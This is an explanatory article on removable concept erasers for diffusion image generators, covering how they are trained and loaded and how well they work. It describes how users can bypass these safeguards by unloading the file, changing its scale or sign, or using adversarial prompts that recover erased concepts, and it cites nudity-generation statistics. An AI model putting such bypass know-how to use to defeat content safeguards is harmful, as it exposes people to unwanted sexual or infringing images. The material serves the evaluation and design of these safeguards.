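# Removable concept erasers for image generators: what they protect against when users choose which adapters load

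## Image generators, adapters and removable erasers

A removable concept eraser is a small file that, while loaded, stops an image generator from producing one particular thing, such as pictures in the style of Vincent van Gogh. It does not change the generator's own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so the generator can produce Van Gogh-style pictures again once the file is unloaded. Researchers and hobbyists have made erasers for artists' styles, cartoon characters, single famous paintings and nudity, out of concern about copyright, privacy and sexual content. Whoever chooses which files to load also decides whether the safeguard is in place.

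### From noise to picture

Most erasers work on diffusion models. To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, in amounts ranging from a little to enough to destroy the picture completely. The network receives the noisy picture, its caption and a number giving the noise level, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise the developer added.

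To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the current image, and the software subtracts part of that prediction. These two steps repeat, often 20 times or more, until a picture is left.

Stable Diffusion, the open-weights family used in most eraser research, follows a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). It denoises a compressed version of the picture, a smaller grid of numbers that a decoder expands at the end, which takes much less computation than denoising the full-size picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers mix these vectors into the half-finished picture at many points in the network. The words "Van Gogh" therefore first affect the image in the cross-attention layers, which makes those layers an obvious place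 to intervene.

Software then strengthens the prompt's pull with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a description, by dropping the description at random during training. At each step of generation the software runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

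guided prediction = e(empty) + α × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Here e is the predicted noise and α, the guidance strength, is greater than 1. Suppose that for one number in the grid the network predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "a village in the style of Van Gogh". The prompt contributes the difference, 0.3. With α at 7, an ordinary setting, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × 0.3 = 2.3. When Ho and Salimans increased guidance, individual pictures got better but the set of pictures became less varied. Erasing uses the same difference between two predictions, with its sign flipped.

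### Adapters and their scale

Each layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. A developer who wants the generator to draw something new can fine-tune it, which means training it further and changing the numbers in W. The result is another full-sized model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, originally for language models. They froze W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes

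y = (W + sBA)x

where s is the scale, a number chosen at loading time.

An adapter stores far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. An adapter of rank 4 has a B of 1,000 by 4 and an A of 4 by 1,000, so it stores 8,000 numbers, under one per cent as many. At rank 1 it stores 2,000. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The drawback is that BA can only make restricted changes. At rank 4, for example, it can change the layer's output in at most four independent directions. Hu and colleagues assumed that useful adaptations are mostly that simple, and on their language tasks LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning.

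LoRA files usually include a strength factor fixed in training. Serving software such as vLLM multiplies this factor by the user's scale, according to vLLM's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) Guide*, so a scale of 1 gives the strength the trainer intended. A scale of 0 gives the base model alone. The arithmetic also allows 0.3, 4, or a negative number, which reverses the adapter's effect.

Common image software lets users set an adapter's strength. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide shows how a few lines of code in Diffusers, a programming library, can load an adapter, name it, set its scale, blend it with others, disable it or unload it. ComfyUI users do the same job by connecting boxes on screen. In the *LoraLoader* box they pick a file from a folder, and they can chain several boxes to apply several files. The strength runs from −100 to 100, though people mostly stay between 0 and 1. *LoraLoaderBypassModelOnly*,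 a variant that leaves the text encoder unchanged, has a default strength of 1. In AUTOMATIC1111, a browser interface, users put the file in a folder and type its name and weight into the prompt, according to the tutorial site Stable Diffusion Art.

These same controls apply to an eraser in LoRA format. It sits in the same folder as the adapters that add a watercolour look or a game character, and the user chooses whether to load it.

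### What it means to erase a concept

Erasing a concept means training a model so that prompts naming the concept produce what a harmless substitute would have produced, while other prompts work as before. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of steering "Van Gogh" to "Artist". The substitute, or surrogate concept, is often an empty prompt, so the developer doesn't have to choose a specific replacement.

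The method that set the pattern is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. The developer keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains another. At each training step the trainable copy denoises some random noise part of the way under the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy then predicts the remaining noise twice, with the words and without them, and the two predictions yield a target:

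target = e(empty) − η × [e(Van Gogh) − e(empty)]

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and η sets how strongly training pushes the prediction away from the style. In the earlier example, with η at 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training moves the second copy's prediction for "Van Gogh" from 0.5 towards −0.1. With η at 0, training would only remove the name's effect on the prediction, while any higher value also steers the copy away from the style. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates.

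When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles were nearly untouched. When they changed the other layers instead, traces of his style also faded from pictures in other artists' styles. This wider effect is unwanted when erasing an artist's style but useful when erasing nudity, which a model may draw even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Some interference seems hard to avoid. On their project page, they concede that for whole classes of objects and for some styles, thorough erasure damages neighbouring concepts.

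"Erasing" overstates what ESD does. The training target changes the model's predictions under certain prompts, but training doesn't test whether the weights could still produce a Van Gogh in some other way. Making erased concepts irrecoverable is an aim of the method and does not follow from the formula, although the 2025 survey describes ESD as achieving it.

### From edited models to eraser files

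ESD addressed a problem with open weights. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored sexual images after the model had generated them. Since the code was public too, users could easily switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training images and trained a new model from scratch, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 risky prompts through both versions. Even after this retraining, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

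Editing the finished weights took far less computation. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, so the edited model was safe to distribute. That claim can only apply to people who have only the edited copy, because anyone who had already downloaded the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 could keep using it.

Three months later, in June 2023, the developer p1atdev released *LECO* (p1atdev, 2023), short for low-rank adaptation for erasing concepts. The code trains ESD's idea into a LoRA and leaves the base model unchanged. The ready-made files included a Van Gogh eraser for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with sample pictures at scales of −1, 0 and 1, and the notes present the tool as a way to emphasise or swap concepts as well as remove them. A widely used kind of adapter-training toolkit now includes LECO. A guide to it on the documentation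 host Mintlify recommends LECO for safety and content filtering, and adds that the file can be "selectively applied or removed at inference time", that is, whenever someone generates a picture. The guide treats this as a convenience, but it is the central weakness when the eraser is meant as a safeguard against the person generating the picture.

In December 2023, *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an academic version of the removable eraser, the semi-permeable membrane (SPM). This rank-one eraser adds about 0.05% to the size of the model. Lyu and colleagues objected that fine-tuning altered images unrelated to the target, more so with each further concept erased, and that developers had to repeat it for every model. An SPM trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked without retraining on version 1.5 and on popular community derivatives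 such as Realistic Vision.

Lyu and colleagues report that erasing one concept from one model takes 1.2 GPU-hours with SPM and 0.7 with ESD, the older method. For 20 concepts across five models, including the time to generate 60 test prompts on each, SPM needs 24.5 hours and ESD about 70, because ESD must erase each concept from each model separately, while SPM trains one eraser per concept and reuses it across models. This saving is useful to service providers, and Lyu and colleagues write about adapting quickly to new laws and social norms, and about alterations that providers would find undesirable. A provider that runs the model itself loses nothing by keeping the eraser in a separate file. But if a publisher releases both files, users can run the model without the eraser, so the publisher loses the protection that ESD had promised.

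Research has continued on both lines. *DyME* (2025) distinguishes static erasure, in which developers fuse the erasers for all concepts, from dynamic erasure, in which they combine separate LoRA erasers as needed. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) adds a gate that screens each prompt and turns the eraser on or off, as SPM's runtime gate already did in a simpler form.

Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which noise should turn into a picture) instead of the noise itself. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts ESD's formula to velocities. However, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that most erasing methods were designed and tested on the Stable Diffusion 1.x generation, and that newer architectures need additional care. Success rates from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how well erasing will work on a generator released this year.

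### Who holds, who loads, who sees

What an eraser protects against depends partly on how well it was trained. It also depends on who holds the base weights, who has loading control (the power to decide which adapters apply and at what scale), and who sees the output. These three factors distinguish four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the base weights | Who has loading control | Who sees the output |
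|---|---|---|---|
| Optional eraser file on open weights | The user | The user | The user alone |
| Eraser merged into open weights | The publisher; the user gets only the sum of base and eraser | The publisher, once, before release | The user alone |
| Hosted service with a choice | The service | The user, request by request | The user and the service |
| Hosted service with forced loading | The service | The service | The user and the service |

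When a model's weights are open and the eraser is an optional file, the user has both and decides whether to load the eraser. The Van Gogh eraser then works as a preference. It is useful to an illustrator who is tired of swirling skies, but anyone who wants them can leave it unloaded.

A publisher can merge the eraser into the model by adding its update BA to the original weights W and releasing the result as one set of weights. Users then have no separate eraser file to leave out. They can still train the merged model further or load other adapters on top of it, and nobody else sees the images they generate.

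A hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines, but if users may choose adapters freely, someone who declines the Van Gogh eraser can generate the same pictures as someone who owns the base model. The service can still see the results, so it can run a classifier on every finished picture, withhold some of them, and notice when an eraser fails. On their own computers, users can disable such a check, as Stable Diffusion's first filter showed.

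Under forced loading, the service applies the eraser to every request, whatever the user selects. In software, the difference between forced loading and free choice can be a single start-up setting. By default, vLLM's image server activates adapters per request, at the scale each request specifies. In another mode, according to the vLLM guide, the operator merges one adapter when the server starts, and the server rejects any request that tries to select its own. The guide isn't about erasers (many of its examples are adapters that speed up generation), but the same mechanism would work for one. The restriction applies only to users, since the operator can still remove the adapter and recover the exact base weights.

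Each of the four arrangements describes a particular copy of a model, so different copies of the same model can fall under different arrangements. A service that forces a Van Gogh eraser onto Stable Diffusion 1.5 controls only the pictures made on its own servers. Anyone can download the same base weights for free, and a user with a suitable graphics card can run them at home without an eraser.

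## What an eraser file contains and what the software must do with it

An SPM, the rank-one eraser from 2023, is a small file with two lists of numbers for each layer it changes. The program that generates the picture has to attach those lists to the right layers and work out how strongly to apply them for each prompt. Newer designs leave even more of the work to the program, so having the right file is only part of loading an eraser correctly.

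### Two lists of numbers per layer

Lyu and colleagues define the SPM by what it does to a single layer:

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

This is the LoRA formula at rank 1, with v_sig as B and v_reg as A. The regulator, v_reg, is a list of numbers as long as the layer's input x. Multiplying v_reg and x entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number, which should be large when the input carries the target concept and close to zero otherwise. The layer multiplies another list, the erasing signal v_sig, by that number and adds the result to its output.

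For example, suppose one number in a layer's output measures how strongly the unfinished picture takes on Van Gogh's style. For the prompt "a village in the style of Van Gogh", the base model gives 1.0. The eraser's v_reg · x is 0.9 and the matching entry in v_sig is −1, so at scale 1 the eraser adds −0.9, leaving a style strength of 0.1. At scale s, the result is 1.0 − 0.9s. A real network spreads a style over many numbers in many layers, but each layer does the same kind of calculation.

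Lyu and colleagues attach a pair of lists of numbers to the linear and convolution layers of the denoising network. They also tried ranks 2, 4 and 8 when erasing Mickey Mouse and found no consistent improvement over rank 1.

The file for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 1.7 MB, according to the notes that accompany SPM's code. CivitAI, a site where people share and run image models, uses SPMs in its own moderation and has the same notes in its copy of the code. The file size matches the 0.05% overhead that Lyu and colleagues report, since 0.05% of the denoising network's roughly 860 million weights is about 430,000 numbers, or 1.7 MB at four bytes each. The notes give the overhead as 0.5%, which is probably a mistake because it would make the file ten times as large.

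### How training sets the numbers

Training adjusts v_reg and v_sig and leaves W alone. It minimises the sum of two losses, one for the target concept and one for everything else. The erasing loss is

L_era = average of ‖ e_SPM(target) − { e(surrogate) − η [e(target) − e(surrogate)] } ‖²

where e_SPM is the noise that the network predicts with the eraser attached and e is its prediction without the eraser. The part in curly brackets is ESD's training target, with a surrogate concept of the developer's choice in place of the empty prompt. If the network predicts 0.5 for "Van Gogh" and 0.4 for the surrogate "a painting", a strength η of 1 gives a target of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

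Lyu and colleagues normally use the empty prompt as the surrogate and set η to 1. In a test on Snoopy, raising η from 0.5 to 10 made the erasure more thorough but changed pictures of other cartoon characters somewhat more. Lyu and colleagues also trained erasers with specific surrogates, including one that turns the Joker into Batman. The same kind of file can therefore rewrite a concept as well as remove it, and they warn that someone could use it to conceal or rewrite particular events.

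Nothing in the erasing loss protects other prompts. An eraser that spoiled every picture could still score well on it, so Lyu and colleagues add an anchoring loss:

L_anc = average of ‖ e_SPM(c) − e(c) ‖²

This penalises any difference that the eraser makes to the prediction for some other concept c. Ideally the average would run over every concept the model knows, which is impossible to compute. It would also partly contradict the erasing loss, because "every concept" includes the target and its synonyms. Training therefore draws a few concepts at each step, with probability proportional to

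(1 − |similarity of c to the target|)^α

With α at its usual setting of 1, a concept with a similarity of 0.2 to "Van Gogh" has a weight of 0.8, and a near-synonym with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. Training protects the distant concept eight times as often, so the eraser can spread to other ways of saying "Van Gogh". Training draws the concepts it protects from the text encoder's continuous space of meanings, so the developer doesn't have to write a list of prompts to protect.

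The total loss is L_era + λ L_anc. Lyu and colleagues set λ to 1,000 and train for 3,000 steps, with four anchoring samples per step. All entries in v_sig start at zero, so at first the eraser has no effect and the anchoring loss is zero. As training proceeds, the large λ heavily penalizes even small changes to other concepts.

### The runtime gate

Anchoring doesn't remove all side effects, and they add up when a provider loads several erasers together. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a runtime gate, which they call facilitated transport. It weakens each eraser on prompts that seem unrelated to its target, in four steps:

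1. The program encodes the target's name and the user's prompt with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents texts and pictures in a common space. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For "Van Gogh" and the prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46.
2. The program splits both texts into tokens, the words or word pieces that the encoder works with, and finds what share of the name's tokens also appear in the prompt. If "Van Gogh" consists of two tokens, both appear, and the share is 1.
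3. It takes the larger of the two numbers, here 1, as the multiplier γ.
4. In every layer, it multiplies the eraser's contribution by γ, so that y = Wx + γ (v_reg · x) v_sig.

The token count corrects for the drop in similarity score when the name is only a small part of a long description. With a γ of 0.46, the eraser in the running example would add only −0.41, and more than half of the Van Gogh style would remain. With a γ of 1, the result is 0.1, as intended.

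The gate limits the damage to images from other prompts. Suppose a request for a Picasso has a similarity of 0.3 to "Van Gogh" and shares no tokens with it. If the eraser at full strength would take 0.2 away from something needed for the Picasso, the gate reduces the loss to 0.06.

Token matching is crude. "A delivery van outside a bakery" contains half of Van Gogh's name, which sets γ to at least 0.5. Keeping the picture intact then depends on the anchoring loss, which seems to work fairly well: Lyu and colleagues found that erasing Mickey Mouse left ordinary mice largely intact. In another of their examples, the prompt named Mickey but the base model hadn't drawn him. The eraser changed the picture anyway, because the gate responds only to the prompt, not to the image.

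When several erasers are loaded, the program computes a separate γ for each and adds up their contributions. Each eraser adds about 0.15 seconds to the three seconds it otherwise takes to generate a picture, so 20 erasers double the time.

Lyu and colleagues tested what anchoring and the gate each contribute by erasing Mickey with and without them and measuring how much pictures of other subjects changed. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical comparison of two sets of pictures, to compare the erased model's pictures with the original model's. Lower values mean less change.

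| Erasing Mickey with | Change to Snoopy | Change to dogs | Change to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 103.5 | 37.8 | 60.6 |
| Anchoring only | 50.3 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| Gate only | 42.3 | 17.7 | 28.3 |
| Anchoring and gate | 31.3 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Adding the gate to an anchored eraser cut the change to images of dogs and legislators by more than half, but it also made the erasure of Mickey look weaker on automatic scores. Lyu and colleagues attribute the stronger scores without the gate to changes elsewhere in the picture, such as the background, and say that Mickey is gone either way. The formula doesn't explain the gap, since any prompt containing "Mickey" should get the full multiplier, as it would without a gate.

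The gate is code in the program that generates the picture. The eraser file can include a label with the target's name, but the program has to compare that name with the prompt. The notes in CivitAI's copy describe three ways to generate pictures with an SPM, and the gate is inactive in two of them. One of those two is loading the file as an ordinary LoRA in AUTOMATIC1111, and the notes warn that the eraser then has a greater effect on concepts other than its target.

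In the running example, ordinary LoRA software still reduces the Van Gogh style to 0.1, because having no gate is equivalent to a γ of 1 for every prompt. But the Picasso loses 0.2 instead of 0.06. For an SPM, then, the missing gate mainly harms people who never asked for the erased concept, which gives them a reason to unload the file.

### Designs that need more from the program

An ordinary LoRA eraser makes the same change to the weights whatever the prompt. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the model forget too broadly and damages related concepts. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 make the change depend on the prompt, which moves more of the eraser into the running program.

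To combine separate erasers as *DyME* does, the program identifies which concepts to suppress in each request and activates only their adapters. It then computes a guided noise prediction with each adapter and averages the predictions. Training discourages the adapters from changing the network in overlapping directions, so they interfere less when several are active.

The averaging matters as much as the files do. In a test that erased two concepts at once, a classifier still found an erased concept in 2% of the images when the adapters were averaged. It found one in 53% of the images, on average, when adapters trained in the same way were combined by two other common methods: merging them into one set of weights, and switching between them during denoising. A general-purpose program could therefore load all the adapters and still erase badly.

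The program must also choose the right adapters. *DyME* describes the list of concepts to suppress as specified by the user in one place and as identified for each prompt in another. The difference matters for a safeguard, because a user who specifies the list can leave Van Gogh off it. In the two-concept test, the design scores 70.5% for preserving other concepts, the same as the base model. That is what one would expect if no adapter was active for unrelated prompts, so the score presupposes that the program selects adapters correctly.

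*Gaussian Core LoRA* uses a single adapter for a broad concept such as violence and reshapes it for each prompt. The change to a layer's weights is

ΔW(z) = g(z) B C(z) A

where z is a compressed summary of the prompt. B and A are the usual LoRA matrices and stay fixed after training, while the program computes g and C afresh for each prompt. Before training, the developer collects prompts that express the concept and fits a small number of overlapping clusters to their summaries. Violence needed five clusters and hate three.

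The gate g depends on r, the prompt's squared distance from the nearest cluster divided by that cluster's cut-off. The gate is 0.92 when r is 0.5, 0.5 at the boundary (r = 1), and 0.08 when r is 1.5. The router then calculates how strongly the prompt belongs to each cluster. A small network turns those shares into the matrix C, which mixes the adapter's internal channels differently for different kinds of violent scene. A fixed maximum limits how far C can differ from the identity matrix, which would leave the channels unchanged.

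The program therefore needs the compression matrix, the cluster centres, widths and cut-offs, and the small network, as well as B and A. Software that recognised only B and A would apply BA at full strength to every prompt, which isn't the eraser that the developer trained. The paper criticises methods that act only during image generation because users can disable the module, but whoever runs the program can disable this design in the same way.

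The gates in SPM and *Gaussian Core LoRA* depend only on the prompt, while the gate in *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) depends on the unfinished picture. Before training, *GRACE* finds the directions in each layer's features that vary most with the target concept. During generation, the program measures how much of the current features lies along those directions. An adapter is mostly off below a threshold and mostly on above it, and a second factor keeps it weak until denoising reaches a stage chosen for that concept. The program must recompute the strength for every layer at every step, using stored directions and settings that a normal LoRA loader doesn't support. Unlike a LoRA, each adapter also contains a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so no single matrix can reproduce its effect and a publisher can't add it to the base weights.

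Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HyperErase*, go furthest by storing no finished erasers. They train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce a LoRA from the user's prompt in one pass. To make the training data, they erased 14 concepts separately with ESD and saved 50 versions of the adapter for each, 700 in all. For prompts outside the 14 concepts, the hypernetwork should produce a LoRA close to zero, which leaves the picture almost unchanged.

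The size of the generated numbers was hard to get right because the hypernetwork produces A and B separately, and if both are slightly too large, the errors multiply in BA. Sun and colleagues therefore store the pattern of the numbers separately from their size, and rescale the pattern when they turn the output back into a LoRA. In their nudity test, a detector counted 621 exposed body parts in the base model's pictures, 359 with the full method, and 464 without the separate treatment of pattern and size. Part of this correction happens each time a program builds an adapter, so skipping that part would make the same hypernetwork produce a different eraser.

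Adding a concept is also riskier than with SPM, where the provider trains one more file and leaves the others unchanged. When Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on the 14 concepts one after another, starting with nudity, later training undid the earlier erasure. The detector's count rose to 666, higher than the base model's.

Sun and colleagues call *HyperErase* the first eraser based on a hypernetwork, but *UnHype*, by Wójcik and colleagues, came out seven months earlier. Both generate LoRA weights from the prompt and aim for weights near zero when the prompt is unrelated. *UnHype* doesn't need a collection of finished erasers, because it trains the hypernetwork to follow the steps that ordinary erasure training would take. It reads the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion already includes, while *HyperErase* requires the program to load a separate language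 encoder.

### What a loader must get right

Even a plain SPM works as its developer intended only if five things are right. The last column gives the remaining style strength for the Van Gogh prompt in the running example, where the correct value is 0.1.

| What must be right | Example of an error | Style strength left |
|---|---|---|
| File | The program loads a Picasso eraser instead | About 1.0 |
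| Base model | The eraser comes from a different model | Unpredictable, if the file loads at all |
| Scale | The user sets 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.55 |
| Sign | The program subtracts the eraser instead of adding it | 1.9 |
| Gate | The program treats the file as an ordinary LoRA | 0.1, with more damage to other pictures |

The target's name may not be enough to identify the file. The ready-made SPMs include two for the Joker, one that replaces him with Batman and one that replaces him with the actor Heath Ledger. Someone checking which eraser is running has to know the surrogate as well as the target.

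The base model has to match because v_reg and v_sig must have the same lengths as the input and output of the layer they modify. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 can share an SPM because they have the same layers, but a model with different layers, such as SDXL, needs its own. A file that fits can still be too weak. When Lyu and colleagues moved their nudity eraser to community models, it failed on some prompts at strength 1 and worked only after they raised it to 2.

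A scale of 1 is therefore not always correct. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling the gate's multiplier for artists' styles, so a real Van Gogh SPM may need a scale of 2 to work as well as it did in their tests. A service that promises to "load the eraser" without stating a scale omits a setting that determines how much of the style remains.

The sign is hard to check by inspecting the file. Flipping the sign of every number in both v_reg and v_sig changes nothing, because the two minus signs cancel. Flipping only one list turns the eraser into an amplifier, so neither list alone shows whether the file erases or amplifies the concept. The simplest check is to generate the same picture with and without the file and compare the results.

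Depending on the design, a faulty gate can cause too much erasure or too little. An SPM without its gate still erases Van Gogh but does extra damage to other content. In *DyME*, if the program fails to recognise that a prompt needs the Van Gogh eraser, that adapter stays off and the style strength remains at 1.0, even though the file is installed and undamaged.

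## How well an eraser works while it stays loaded

Forced loading can ensure that the right eraser file runs at the right scale, but the eraser may still miss its target or damage something else. No loading arrangement can therefore do better than the eraser's test results while loaded. The easiest case is a cooperative user, such as a teacher who wants no nudity in classroom pictures or an illustrator who wants to avoid imitating a protected style.

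### Nudity that nobody asked for

Early versions of Stable Diffusion often produced images that users might not have wanted. To measure this, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built a test set called I2P (inappropriate image prompts). They searched Lexica, a public collection of generated pictures and their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases about hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts for the top 250 pictures for each keyword and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of these as toxic.

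Schramowski and colleagues then generated ten images per I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The share was 35% for the sexual category and 52% for shocking images. These figures overstate the risk in everyday use because Lexica's search compared the keywords with the pictures, so I2P consists largely of prompts that had already produced something close to the keyword. One classifier also flagged harmless pictures, at a rate the researchers put at roughly 9%.

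Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three people label one image for each I2P prompt. The labellers found nudity, violence or horror in 41% of the images, but nudity in only 15.5%. The lower figure is the better estimate for a user worried only about nudity, and it applies only to prompts like these.

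Schramowski and colleagues also tested prompts closer to an innocent request. They combined a short, neutral phrase about the human body with the names of 50 countries and generated 100 images for each country. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%. They attribute the difference to the training images, which came from the web and associated some nationalities with pornography. A prompt filter would not have helped, because the words were harmless.

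### What SPM achieved

Lyu and colleagues tested SPM on objects, styles and nudity. For objects, they erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 800 pictures of each concept from 80 prompt templates. They measured how much of Snoopy was left with the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a name, and again used FID to measure the change to pictures of other subjects. They compared SPM with ESD and two other fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia.

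| Method | Snoopy's CLIP score (lower means more erased) | Change to Mickey | Change to dogs | Change to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| SPM | 55.5 | 28.4 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| ESD | 44.5 | 129.1 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 | 110.9 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 53.6 | 75.7 | 47.4 |

SPM did far less damage than the others, but ESD erased Snoopy more thoroughly. In a second test, CLIP classified each picture as more like Snoopy or more like the surrogate. It matched 78% of ESD's pictures to the surrogate, but only 20% of SPM's. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's erasure sufficient and point to sample pictures without a recognisable Snoopy. They may be right, because CLIP is a crude measure of whether Snoopy is recognisable, but a few samples are weak evidence about 800 pictures.

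The results for styles were better. Lyu and colleagues used 20 prompts per artist and generated 20 pictures from each. Erasing Van Gogh's style with SPM lowered its CLIP score from 74.0 to 51.8, close to the 50.6 with ESD. SPM changed pictures in Picasso's style by 35 on the FID scale and those in Rembrandt's by 56, while ESD changed them by 95 and 93. SPM therefore altered other artists' pictures noticeably, but CLIP still recognised them, and Picasso's score fell only from 70.2 to 69.0.

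An eraser can also target a single painting, so someone worried about copies of one famous work doesn't have to give up the artist's whole style. Lyu and colleagues erased *The Starry Night* and compared pictures generated before and after with a copy-detection score, which is higher for more similar pictures. The score was 0.09 for *The Starry Night*, 0.87 for Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night* and 0.84 for his *Sunflowers*.

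For nudity, Lyu and colleagues needed a more aggressive eraser. They trained it for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000, cut the weight on protecting other concepts to a tenth, and ran it at double strength. On the I2P prompts, the detector NudeNet found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts in the resulting pictures than in the base model's. It found less than 30% fewer in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images. Counts that Gandikota and colleagues published for the same two models imply a 48% reduction, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same prompts.

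An 85% reduction leaves about one in seven exposed body parts. If images with nudity fell in the same proportion, their share on I2P would drop from 15.5% to about 2.3%. A single user might accept that rate, but a service handling a million such requests would still produce about 23,000 images with nudity. Lyu and colleagues write that the eraser does not yet meet their expectations for a safe service, and they recommend combining it with other safeguards.

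They also report that erasing Mickey distorts Minnie. They leave open whether an eraser should remove only the character or also features such as the round black ears. On community models, their cat eraser raised a similar problem by turning cartoon cats into people, many of whom still had cat ears.

### Too narrow and too broad

People often describe what they want without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasers on 206 concepts, using prompts that named the concept and prompts that only described it. Most erasers were noticeably less effective against the descriptions. For example, a model with "dog" erased could still generate a dog from a sentence about a loyal, playful companion with a wagging tail.

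This weakness matters for SPM because its runtime gate will often keep the eraser below full strength when the prompt doesn't name the target. Wei and colleagues list SPM among the methods whose developers tested them only on prompts that name the target. That is true of SPM's object and style tests, but many of the I2P prompts in its nudity test don't mention nudity.

Erasers also damage concepts close to the target. Most of the methods in *EMMA* damaged similar-looking concepts more than randomly chosen ones, and some made pictures of people show men and white people more often. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found distortions and artifacts in images of closely related concepts. Erasers can remove too little or too much, even for the same kind of object. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "car" left "red car" intact, while erasing "red car"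 damaged "red bus".

*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) compares a new LoRA eraser with ten other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether the target was gone and whether other concepts remained. The table shows averages for a cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet. UCE uses a formula to edit the layers that process the prompt, without step-by-step training. MACE combines such edits with LoRA training.

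| Method | Target style gone | Related concepts kept | General concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 29% | 93% | 87% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| Concept Ablation | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| TILDE | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| MACE | 100% | 3% | 1% |

MACE removed Van Gogh's style by leaving the model barely able to draw anything on request. It would have ranked first in a test that measured only whether the style was gone.

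TILDE protects other concepts by specifying how likely each possible picture should be after erasure:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−E)

E is a penalty based on how closely a picture matches the target, as measured by CLIP. It is zero up to a threshold and rises steeply above it. Suppose two pictures are equally likely before training, one with no trace of Van Gogh's style and an E of 0, and one in his style with an E of 3. After ideal training, the second would be about 5% as likely as the first, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. Two pictures below the threshold would keep their relative odds.

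The threshold was essential for preserving other concepts. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu, TILDE kept 76% of related concepts and 88% of general ones. Without the threshold, training penalised every picture a little, and those figures fell to 8% and 49%.

### Removed or only out of reach

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an eraser can stop a model from producing a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, when a prompt names it. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to produce the concept by any route. Guidance-based avoidance redirects the prompt through training, but leaves much of what the model learned about the concept in place.

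Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three styles. With ordinary prompts, all seven looked successful, as a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures. In the hardest test with adversarial prompts, which are designed to recover the erased concept, the classifier found it in 71% of the pictures from UCE and 66% of those from the cross-attention version of ESD, but in only 0.6% of those from gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

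Gradient ascent's resistance came with lower accuracy on unrelated concepts, at 52% compared with 75% for UCE and 71% for ESD. Some methods withstood one kind of test but failed another, so withstanding a single attack doesn't establish that a concept is gone.

As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of the erasure, gradient ascent tended to replace the erased concept with one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied pictures. This also fits their account, because a model that has lost a concept but still follows the prompt should produce the nearest thing it can, while a model that no longer follows the prompt could produce almost anything.

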